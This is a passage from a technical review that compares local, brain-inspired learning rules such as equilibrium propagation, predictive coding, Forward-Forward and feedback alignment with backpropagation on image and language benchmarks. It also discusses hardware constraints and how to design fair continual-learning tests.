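MNIST consists of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The task is too easy for its scores to distinguish good learning rules from mediocre ones. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) reports 91.9% accuracy from a locally trained network with only 20 neurons per layer.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, which are colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes. Network design matters much more here. In the same paper, backpropagation scored 62.5% with a fully connected network and 84.4% with a small convolutional one, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in the image. Nearly all the best results for local rules depend on this weight sharing, although neurons in different parts of a brain could hardly keep their weights identical.

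ImageNet is far harder, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks usually take in each image at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 784 for MNIST. Random guessing is right one time in a thousand. Top-1 error is how often the network's first answer is wrong, and top-5 error is how often the correct class is missing from its five highest-ranked answers.

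In 2018, Sergey Bartunov, Adam Santoro and colleagues tested feedback alignment and target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity instead of an error. Many of the methods did well on MNIST but were clearly worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and far worse on ImageNet. The Hyperspherical Forward-Forward paper lists the ImageNet accuracy of their feedback alignment network as 6.9%. Researchers still cite the 2018 study as evidence that such rules do not scale.

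### Equilibrium propagation on full-size ImageNet

Kerjan and colleagues showed in June 2026 that one local rule scales to ImageNet. They trained a ten-layer convolutional predictive coding network for 50 passes through the full-size photographs. The network reached a top-1 error of 33.81% and a top-5 error of 13.23% with centred equilibrium propagation, compared with 32.35% and 12.20% with backpropagation. Nudging only once per example, in a random direction, gave 34.73% and 14.02%.

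For comparison, AlexNet, the network whose 2012 result made deep learning popular, had a top-5 error of 15.3%. Earlier predictive coding networks had not scaled beyond Tiny ImageNet, where the best top-1 error was 44.69%. The best earlier result for equilibrium propagation was 54.0%, on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

On smaller images, a five-layer network did equally well with both methods. The table gives top-1 error in per cent for two loss functions.

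| Dataset | Squared error, equilibrium propagation | Squared error, backpropagation | Cross-entropy, equilibrium propagation | Cross-entropy, backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.1 | 30.1 | 34.7 | 34.2 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 59.8 |

The choice of loss changed the error by up to 11 points, compared with at most half a point for the choice of learning method. Kerjan and colleagues made the comparison fair by first tuning the settings that both methods share, such as the learning rate, and then tuning the nudge and the settling separately.

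Updating all the layers at once during settling worked badly, so Kerjan and colleagues alternated between even and odd layers. They also changed how strongly feedback could activate a unit whose forward input was negative. Without this change, training on CIFAR-10 with five settling steps became unstable and ended with an error of 23.0% instead of 7.8%. Increasing the number of steps to ten also solved the problem.

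The ten-layer network is shallow by modern standards, and its 67.7% accuracy under backpropagation is well below the 76% of a standard 50-layer image network. Adding two skip connections changed little, with top-1 errors of 33.92% for equilibrium propagation and 32.40% for backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues expect better results from deeper networks with more skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales activity using averages over a batch, but these networks would take much longer to settle. The method also leaves the weight transport problem unsolved. It is unknown whether analogue hardware could carry out the settling efficiently.

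### Rules that send no error between layers

Hyperspherical Forward-Forward turns every layer into a classifier. It scales the layer's activity $h$ to length one and compares it with a learned prototype $v_c$ for each class $c$. In the simplest version, with one prototype per class, the score and the loss are

$$g_c = \frac{h^{\top}v_c}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad L = \log\left(1 + e^{-(g_y - g_{\text{other}})}\right)$$

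where $y$ is the correct class and $g_{\text{other}}$ is a soft maximum of the scores for all the other classes. If the correct class scores 0.8 and the others 0.6, the loss is 0.60. If these scores are reversed, it is 0.80. The prototypes of the wrong classes do the work of the negative images in Hinton's original algorithm. They also let the network classify an image in a single pass, about 40 times faster than the original with 100 classes.

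Each layer trains while the earlier ones stay frozen, and gradients flow only within the layer being trained. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained this way reached 83.08% accuracy, compared with 84.37% for backpropagation. On ImageNet, VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, reached only 25.70%, compared with the paper's backpropagation baseline of 71.59%.

Hyperspherical Forward-Forward comes close to backpropagation on CIFAR-10, but the baseline is weak because the network is too small for backpropagation to reach its best accuracy. Backpropagation reached 92.0% in the five-layer network of Kerjan and colleagues. Adding layers barely improved Hyperspherical Forward-Forward, which scored 83.18% with three layers and 83.48% with eleven.

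The paper also reports 65.96% accuracy on ImageNet with transfer learning. Backpropagation had already trained the convolutional layers, and the local rule trained only the layers on top. This shows that the local rule can train a good classifier on good features, but not that it can learn those features itself.

SoftHebb scores 27.83% on ImageNet even though its hidden layers use no labels. This is slightly better than Hyperspherical Forward-Forward, which uses labels in every layer. But both score far below any well-trained backpropagation network.

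Accuracies that one paper reports for another's method need caution, because a poor score may reflect the implementation more than the rule. The comparison that includes these SoftHebb and feedback alignment figures also lists equilibrium propagation at 10.32% on CIFAR-10, which is about chance, whereas Kerjan and colleagues obtained 92.2%.

People designed all of these rules by hand. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026) uses a computer search instead. The program builds a separate loss for each layer from products of nearby inputs, weights and outputs, and adjusts the coefficients until following these losses also lowers the loss of the whole network. On a reduced version of MNIST, with five classes and a single row of 28 pixels per digit, the discovered rule scored 67%, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% for a network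 whose first layer stayed random. Fixing the first layer to the principal components of the data, which a Hebbian rule from the 1980s can find, gave 68%.

### Gradients that stop after a few layers

One compromise is to use backpropagation within small groups of layers but not between them. *LocalProp* (Grigore, Georgescu and Ionescu, 2026) divided ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, into 14 groups. Each group first learned without labels, by predicting its own features for hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. It then learned from labels through its own small classifier.

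LocalProp reached 55.75% on ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for full backpropagation. The true gap is probably a little wider, because the backpropagation result is a published figure for the standard network, while the LocalProp network was about 1.2 times larger. Removing the extra channels lowered LocalProp's accuracy to 52.19%. Training locally from scratch, without the unlabelled stage, gave 47.36%. Decoupled greedy learning, an older method that gives each group a small auxiliary network during training, did slightly better than LocalProp, at 57.14%.

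The loss was much larger in a vision transformer with 12 blocks, which scored 37.12% with LocalProp and 76.87% with full backpropagation. Grigore and colleagues then varied how many blocks the gradient could cross on CIFAR-10:

| Blocks trained together | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76.69% |
| 4 | 86.22% |
| 12 (full backpropagation) | 87.29% |

Four blocks recovered 90% of the difference while using 58% less memory than full backpropagation. To see where the one-block version fell behind, Grigore and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of each block. The features improved quickly over the early blocks and then stopped improving, whereas under full backpropagation they kept improving with depth. If early blocks don't learn features that later blocks can build on, the later blocks can end up contributing very little.

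### Feedback alignment in deeper networks

Feedback alignment and DFA do send an error to every layer, but through random weights. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026), in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, confirmed that this breaks down as networks get deeper and found a way to improve it. These are their ImageNet accuracies, in per cent:

| Network | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | DFA |
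|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| AlexNet, with both changes | 56.6 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 60.3 | Training failed | Training failed |
| ResNet-18, with both changes | 68.2 | 27.4 | 17.6 |

The two changes are batch normalisation and Muon, an optimiser that makes each update equally strong in all the directions it covers. They help because random feedback pushes the weights in too few directions. Boeshertz and colleagues measured this with the effective rank. If $p_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total strength of the updates, then

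$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right)$$

Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2, while a 90% to 10% split in strength gives only 1.38. In a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, 100 successive backpropagation updates had an effective rank of nearly 100. With feedback alignment, the effective rank ended at 12, so the updates kept changing the weights in similar directions.

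In the same network, the cosine between feedback alignment's updates and the true gradient rose early in training and then stalled at a low value. Muon raised this cosine, and accuracy went from 58.3% to 69.8%. Adding random noise to the updates, which also spreads them over more directions, did not help. However, Muon is not a local rule, because it needs the whole matrix of weight changes before it can adjust any of them. Batch normalisation is not local either, since it needs averages over many images.

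Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, attribute DFA's weakness to using the same feedback for every image. With the output error $e$ and the summed inputs $z_l$ of layer $l$, both backpropagation and DFA can be written as

$$\delta_l = \left(A_l\,e\right)\odot\sigma'(z_l)$$

In DFA, $A_l$ is a fixed random matrix, whereas in backpropagation $A_l$ describes how a small change in the layer's activity would affect the output. That effect depends on the image because, for example, a later unit that is silent for an image doesn't pass the change on. Nonlinear DFA attaches a small two-layer network to each hidden layer, trains it to predict the label from that layer's activity, and calculates $A_l$ from this network instead of from the layers above.

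On ImageNet, a nonlinear version of direct feedback alignment (DFA) raised the accuracy of a 32-layer network with skip connections from 44.20% to 61.28%, compared with 69.22% for backpropagation. In a small vision transformer, ordinary DFA barely learned, reaching 0.72% accuracy, while the nonlinear version reached 66.27% and backpropagation 73.58%.

But these networks had only three modules, with ordinary backpropagation inside each, which probably explains much of why plain DFA did better here than in the experiments of Boeshertz and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, dividing the 32-layer network into 16 modules instead of four lowered plain DFA's accuracy from 72.7% to 60.6%, and the nonlinear version's from 85.4% to 81.5%. Backpropagation scored 92.2%. The stand-in networks also learn by backpropagation through their own two layers.

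### Predictive coding with more than a hundred layers

Until recently, very deep predictive coding networks were almost impossible to train. The thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* introduced a way to scale the weights that made training stable beyond 100 layers and gave competitive accuracy on simple image classification. Large datasets such as ImageNet remained a challenge for such deep networks.

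One obstacle is that the error fades as it spreads back from the output, so the early layers hardly learn. Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, give each layer an extra memory $\lambda_l$ that adds up its prediction error $\varepsilon_l$ while the network settles:

$$\lambda_l \leftarrow \lambda_l + \alpha\,\varepsilon_l$$

The sum of $\lambda_l$ and $\varepsilon_l$ then replaces the error in the settling equations and the weight update. The factor $\alpha$ sets how fast the memory builds up. As the memory grows, it pushes the layer's activity back towards its original value. In a linear network, $\varepsilon_l$ eventually falls to zero and $\lambda_l$ equals the backpropagation error with the sign reversed.

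In the one-unit network used earlier to introduce backpropagation, with an input of 1, weights of 0.5 and 2, and a target of 0, backpropagation's derivative for the first weight was 2. In ordinary predictive coding, the hidden activity settles from 0.5 to 0.1, which leaves an error of −0.4. With the extra memory, the activity returns to 0.5 and $\lambda$ reaches −2, so the first weight changes as it would under backpropagation.

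Seely and Gould tested networks of 8 to 128 layers, with 8 to 128 units per layer, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With twice as many settling steps as layers, their method matched backpropagation at every size, while ordinary predictive coding fell behind in deep, narrow networks. These datasets hardly need 128 layers, though. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with an 18-layer convolutional network, their method beat ordinary predictive coding but not backpropagation.

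### Language models

There is little evidence on language tasks. In 2020 Julien Launay and colleagues trained a Transformer with DFA, and it learned but predicted text less well than one trained with backpropagation. CMP, the byte-by-byte system, also performed worse than a Transformer.

*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) trained a predictive coding Transformer on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles, with 48.1 million tokens of each. The largest language models train on trillions. Ordinary settling was slow in this network, so the method uses the curvature of the energy to calculate the nudged state in a single step. That calculation would be difficult to do with local signals. The paper's baseline is the same recurrent model trained with gradients calculated at the point where the network settles. This comparison tests the learning method, but not whether the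 model can compete with a standard Transformer.

### The results side by side

The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. The baselines for LocalProp and for Hyperspherical Forward-Forward on ImageNet are less well matched than the others. The LocalProp baseline is a published figure, and the Hyperspherical Forward-Forward one probably is too, because it equals the accuracy of a widely used downloadable VGG16.

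| Rule | Network | Images | Where training uses labels | Local rule | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation | 5-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | Output | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Hyperspherical Forward-Forward | Small convolutional | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | Every layer | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| SoftHebb | Three hidden layers | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | Final classifier only | 80.3 | 84.0 |
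| Nonlinear DFA, 16 modules | ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10, 32×32 | Output and feedback networks | 81.5 | 92.2 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 5-layer convolutional | ImageNet, 32×32 | Output | 40.0 | 40.2 |
| Equilibrium propagation | 10-layer convolutional | ImageNet, 224×224 | Output | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Nonlinear DFA, 3 modules | ResNet-32 | ImageNet | Output and feedback networks | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| LocalProp | ResNet-50, enlarged | ImageNet, 224×224 | Every group, after unlabelled training | 55.8 | 76.1 |
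| DFA with both changes | AlexNet | ImageNet | Output | 26.2 | 56.6 |
| Feedback alignment with both changes | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | Output | 27.4 | 68.2 |
| Hyperspherical Forward-Forward | VGG16 | ImageNet | Every layer | 25.7 | 71.6 |

### Accuracy follows the gradient

On ImageNet, the rules that stay closest to the true gradient lose the least accuracy. The networks in the table differ too much for that comparison alone to prove this, but experiments within single studies support it. LocalProp improved when the gradient could cross more blocks, and DFA got worse when the gradient could cross fewer layers. Among the versions of DFA that Lin, Fan and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, the most accurate was the one whose error signals best matched backpropagation's. Predictive coding performed as well as backpropagation in deep, narrow networks once the extra memory aligned its updates with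 the gradient.

SoftHebb is an exception to this pattern. It uses no output error, yet on ImageNet it does about as well as the improved versions of feedback alignment. The exact gradient is also not the best possible update. Muon changes the gradient's proportions, and adding it, with no other change, raised backpropagation's ImageNet accuracy in ResNet-18 from 60.3% to 65.9%. So a rule might do well without copying backpropagation, as long as each layer gets good information about how it affects the output. So far, the local rules that have come close to backpropagation on ImageNet get that information by approximating the gradient.

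Those same rules are the least likely to produce a different pattern of forgetting from backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues found that changing the batch size altered the shape of the learning curve on CIFAR-100, but replacing backpropagation with equilibrium propagation did not. SoftHebb and ordinary DFA could produce a larger difference, but they are much less accurate on difficult images.

Seely and Gould face the same conflict within predictive coding. When their method has fully settled, the hidden activities are back at their original values, so it loses prospective configuration, predictive coding's supposed advantage. Letting the memory $\lambda_l$ leak a little keeps much of prospective configuration and most of the match with backpropagation. Their benchmarks use shuffled data, so it is not yet known whether a network trained this way would also forget less.

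## Why might benchmark accuracy favour backpropagation?

Most benchmark scores for local rules come from a single accuracy test after many passes through shuffled images. They don't measure how well a network performs while the data is changing, what it retains or what resources it needs to run, all of which matter for continual learning. Backpropagation also benefits from decades of hardware and software development that suited it. But neither point explains the whole accuracy gap, because these benchmarks correctly measure a weakness in some local rules.

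### How the score can reverse a ranking

This example compares two learners using invented figures. Whenever the data changes, the slow learner gets its next 60 predictions wrong and is then right 95% of the time. The quick learner gets 10 wrong and is then right 80% of the time. In the ordered tests below, each learner sees each example once and predicts the answer before learning from it.

| Test | Slow learner | Quick learner |
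|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy after many shuffled passes | 95% | 80% |
| Average during one ordered pass, with a change every 100 examples | 38% | 72% |
| Average during one ordered pass, with a change every 1,000 examples | 89% | 79% |

The quick learner wins only if the data changes at least once every 326 examples or so, so an ordered stream doesn't automatically reverse the usual ranking. The average also doesn't measure retention, since a learner that forgot everything at each change could get the same score. Final accuracy can hide an early lead like the one predictive coding has in small networks, but nobody has shown that predictive coding behaves like the quick learner on a long stream.

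Accuracy scores also don't measure memory use, including the memory backpropagation needs to store activity for its backward pass. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* suggests that energy-based methods don't need this storage, so their memory use depends on the network's width and not its depth. This is doubtful for predictive coding, because every layer has to hold its activity while the network settles, but it is more plausible for the Forward-Forward algorithm.

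Energy is harder to compare because most published savings are projections. The same review cites a spiking version of equilibrium propagation with projected savings of several orders of magnitude over graphics processors. The Loihi 2 experiments did measure energy, but they compared different algorithms on different chips.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware once held back backpropagation itself. Researchers had combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but the processors of the time were poor at the large matrix multiplications that deep networks need. Graphics processors, designed for video games and animation, were later found to be good at them. In 2012 a Google team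 used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Chip designers have since optimised for the operations that deep networks already use, which makes unusual designs harder to test. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on specialised ones. When she wrote, developing a new chip typically took two to three years and cost $30–80 million. She admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

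Unsuitable hardware mainly slows training with local rules. Kerjan and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation on ImageNet, but only with far longer training. Slow training can also lower accuracy indirectly, because researchers have less opportunity to find good settings or try larger networks.

Researchers also test local rules with network designs, starting weights and optimisers developed for backpropagation. In deep linear networks, for example, PyTorch's default starting weights removed predictive coding's advantage in target alignment. Settings chosen for backpropagation may suit equilibrium propagation, which follows nearly the same gradient, but a Hebbian rule might need a different network.

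### The cost of simulating a network that settles

A graphics processor simulates settling in small steps. At each step, a layer's activity moves by a fraction $\lambda$ of the force on it, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025), in *ePC*, showed that this is why the error signal in predictive coding fades on its way back from the output. The first signal to reach layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers is roughly proportional to

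$$\lambda^{L-l}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the signal ten layers from the output is $10^{-10}$ of its original size. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds away such a small number when adding it to an activity near 1, so the activity doesn't change until the signal has grown. In a 20-layer network, the signal took nearly 100 steps to reach the first layer. If the simulation stops earlier, the first layers don't learn.

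Goemaere and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the errors instead of the activities. They run an ordinary forward pass but add an error $\varepsilon_l$ to each layer's output. The final prediction then depends directly on all the errors, so the automatic differentiation used for backpropagation can calculate how to change them all at once. The network settled into the same state more than 100 times faster, and the weights then received the usual predictive coding update. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss.

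| Network | Predictive coding, ordinary simulation | Predictive coding, error-based simulation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-layer convolutional | 86.7 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| 7-layer convolutional | 77.8 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| 9-layer convolutional | 76.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 |

The ordinary result for ResNet-18 comes from an earlier benchmark because training was unstable in the new experiments. Even without that row, these results suggest that much of predictive coding's poor performance in deeper networks came from the simulation. *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) likewise attributes the fading signal to digital simulation rather than to predictive coding itself. Carefully chosen starting weights and many more settling steps also help, but they are demanding for the simple, low-precision chips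 the paper targets.

The error-based method is not local, so it is a research tool rather than a model of the brain. Goemaere and colleagues also found that tuning consistently favoured settings that made predictive coding approximate backpropagation. Researchers who choose settings by their accuracy on shuffled images may therefore remove the differences from backpropagation that could matter in continual learning.

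### Would a dedicated chip be faster?

According to Goemaere and colleagues, no analogue hardware for predictive coding exists yet. In *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023) point out that updating all the layers in parallel would not remove the delay, because the error still moves only one layer per step. They proved that the versions of predictive coding they studied are slower than backpropagation under identical conditions.

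Oh (2026), in *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation*, reaches the opposite conclusion under different conditions. In this design, every neuron has its own small digital core, which stores the neuron's weights and activity. The cores work in parallel, but each handles its connections one at a time. If a neuron has $J$ inputs and sends output to $K$ others, one update takes a number of clock cycles proportional to $J + K$. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million connections between them, but an update would take only a few thousand cycles.

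The comparison is with a machine that processes those million connections one at a time. A graphics processor handles many at once, and a chip built for backpropagation could also give each neuron its own core. The cycle count covers only one update, but an error needs several updates to cross a deep network. The version of predictive coding that Oh uses changes the weights during settling, so it only approximates the backpropagation gradient.

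The experiments were also small. A Python model of the design learned five simple functions and was tested on the same points it was trained on. A small network of cores passed the standard checks on a chip layout, but Oh reports no measurements of speed or energy from a manufactured chip. Moving data between memory and processor takes much of the time and energy in ordinary computers, and the design shows how locality could reduce that movement. It does not establish that predictive coding would beat backpropagation if both had dedicated hardware.

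### What the benchmarks get right

Better hardware would not give an early layer information about which features are useful to later layers. Suppose, in another invented example, that a narrow first layer can pass on only two features of an image. Feature A predicts the correct label 70% of the time. Features B and C are useless separately, but together they determine the label, which depends on whether they match. A first layer trained to predict the label from a weighted sum of its own features will keep A, so the next layer never receives both B and C and cannot combine them. Backpropagation can correct this, because the error from the next layer also trains the first.

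Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, studied this problem in Forward-Forward networks. Their theory identifies two difficulties. One is that every layer learns from inputs that keep changing, because the layers below it are learning too. If $V_k$ is the average amount by which the layers' losses exceed their best values after $k$ steps, then under certain conditions

$$V_k \leq \left(1-\frac{\eta\mu}{2}\right)^k V_0 + C$$

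Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ measures how strong the gradient remains as a layer approaches its best loss. The first term shrinks towards zero, but the constant $C$ does not. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the loss must stop falling. But in a small test with 2 to 16 layers, the loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps and then levelled off at a value that depended on depth.

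The other difficulty is that different inputs can produce increasingly similar activity in deeper layers. The error signals then become similar too, and extra layers learn little new. In backpropagation, two images that need different corrections at the output also produce different error signals in earlier layers, which helps to keep their activity distinct.

This part of the theory relies on strong assumptions. The result for Forward-Forward assumes that the weights of successive layers are independent random draws, which is not true of trained weights. The result for backpropagation assumes that errors pass backwards in nearly the same way for every input. Wu and colleagues found support for this assumption only in untrained networks given random inputs. Nonlinear DFA improved accuracy by letting the feedback depend on the image, which suggests that the assumption may fit trained networks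 less well.

Their experiments are more convincing. They divided a 12-layer convolutional network into blocks and let gradients pass within each block but not between blocks. The number of directions in the table is an effective rank, which measures how varied a layer's error signals are.

| Layers per block | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Average directions in the error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strictly local) | 53.0% | 2.2 |
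| 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 12 (one block) | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Keeping the Forward-Forward objective but letting the gradient cross the whole network closed almost 80% of the gap to backpropagation. All versions used the same images, so shuffled data cannot explain the improvement. The remaining 7 points probably reflect the objective, which only trains a layer to separate real data from negative data.

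Wu and colleagues also tested whether more varied updates would let Forward-Forward match backpropagation. In a smaller network, they made each weight update equally strong in every direction without changing its overall size. Forward-Forward's accuracy rose from 47.4% to 57.7%, but backpropagation scored 79.0% with the same change.

The gap also grew with scale for Transformers trained on web text. The table gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In the middle column, each layer learns to predict the next token, which is a more informative objective than Forward-Forward's.

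| Model size | Forward-Forward | Separate prediction at each layer | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million weights | 516 | 166 | 138 |
| 30 million weights | 275 | 64 | 48 |
| 124 million weights | 258 | 42 | 28 |

The layer-by-layer method's perplexity was 1.2 times that of backpropagation in the smallest model and 1.5 times in the largest. For Forward-Forward, the ratio rose from 3.7 to 9.2. These results apply only to rules that send no error between layers, and not to equilibrium propagation or predictive coding.

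### Continual-learning tests have faults too

The usual tests of continual learning have misled researchers before, although testing on ordered data would seem fairer to local rules. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) showed that these tests can mislead by using a deliberately crude method. The method keeps a small store of examples, balanced between classes. When the store is full and a new class arrives, it deletes random examples from the largest class to make room. It learns nothing from the stream itself. When asked for a prediction, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples.

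GDumb matched or beat recent continual-learning methods in almost all of the tests, often by a large margin, even though the tests came from the papers that introduced those methods. A method can therefore score well on a continual-learning benchmark without learning continually. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* makes a similar point about features.

In that 2024 paper, fixed random features of the raw pixels, with a simple classifier, consistently outperformed features that deep networks had learned from the stream. Any local rule should have to beat this baseline too, especially since random hidden weights already accounted for much of SoftHebb's accuracy.

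Prabhu and colleagues also criticise the tests, most of which divide the classes into separate tasks with sharp boundaries. A robot in a living room would instead meet new and familiar objects in any order. The standard measures of forgetting compare accuracy before and after each task, so they stop working properly when old and new classes appear together.

The scenario matters just as much. EWC does very well on Split-MNIST when the network is given the task identity but barely helps in the class-incremental version, so a Split-MNIST score means very little unless the paper names the scenario. A low forgetting score also means very little without a measure of how much the network learned, as the comparison between CMP and a Transformer showed.

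A method that learns from each example once can still be slow. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory has to solve a separate optimisation problem when it updates the weights, which takes a long time. GDumb's accuracy depends heavily on computation. With 500 stored CIFAR-10 images, Prabhu and colleagues raised it from 28.4% after 8 passes through the images to 47.5% after 512 passes.

### Tests that limit time and computation

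More recent tests take computation into account. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) gave every method the same amount of computation per step on two large image datasets. Existing methods did worse than a simple baseline, and the gap widened as that amount was reduced. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), new data keeps arriving while a method trains, so a slow method has to make predictions with an outdated model.

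Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DuoCL*, express the time limit as a ratio. Suppose that examples arrive at a rate of $r$ per second in batches of $b$, and that the device can perform $P$ training operations per second. The computation available for each batch, and the ratio between what a method needs and what it has, are

$$F_{\text{avail}} = \frac{Pb}{r}, \qquad \rho = \frac{F_{\text{req}}}{F_{\text{avail}}}$$

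If $\rho$ is 3, the method trains on one batch and misses the next two. This would be a serious problem for settling methods on present hardware. On a device just fast enough for backpropagation, the ImageNet run times of Kerjan and colleagues imply that centred equilibrium propagation could train on only about one batch in 12, and the single-nudge version on one in 7. Hebbian rules and DFA would miss far fewer batches, because their updates take little computation.

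DuoCL combines backpropagation with updates that need little computation. For every batch, it adds the network's features to running totals, from which it can calculate a classifier directly. It occasionally uses backpropagation to adjust the features on a small sample of recent data, then corrects the totals to match. Averaged over four datasets and three computation budgets, it was 9.67 percentage points more accurate during the stream than the best method that relied on gradients alone. The per-batch updates are not local, because calculating the classifier requires correlations between all the features. A real-time test therefore favours learning that needs little computation, whether or not the rule is local.

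### What a fair test would need

A fair test has to separate the effect of the learning rule from the effects of the network, the protection against forgetting and the hardware. It could work like this:

- The local rule and backpropagation train the same network with the same objective and the same access to labels. Both run without protection, and then with the same replay or sparse code.
- The baselines include GDumb, frozen random features and backpropagation with slower learning in the hidden layers. Joint training provides the ceiling.
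- The data arrives once, in a realistic order and at a fixed rate, without task markers. Some changes are gradual, others are abrupt, and some old material returns. The researchers repeat the test with several different orders.
- Each learner predicts before it learns, and misses data if it is too slow.
- Every method gets the same number of tuning runs, on a different stream from the one used for the final test.
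- The results include accuracy during the stream, accuracy on new material, and regular tests of old material with both the original output layer and a newly trained classifier. They also include total memory, delay and measured energy.

The researchers should then repeat the comparison, giving each method the network design, starting weights and hardware that suit it best, within the same limits on memory and power. If the local rule retains more in the matched comparison while learning new material equally well, the advantage comes from the rule itself. If it does better only in the repeat, the advantage would come from the whole system, though it may still be the better choice for a robot or a sensor.
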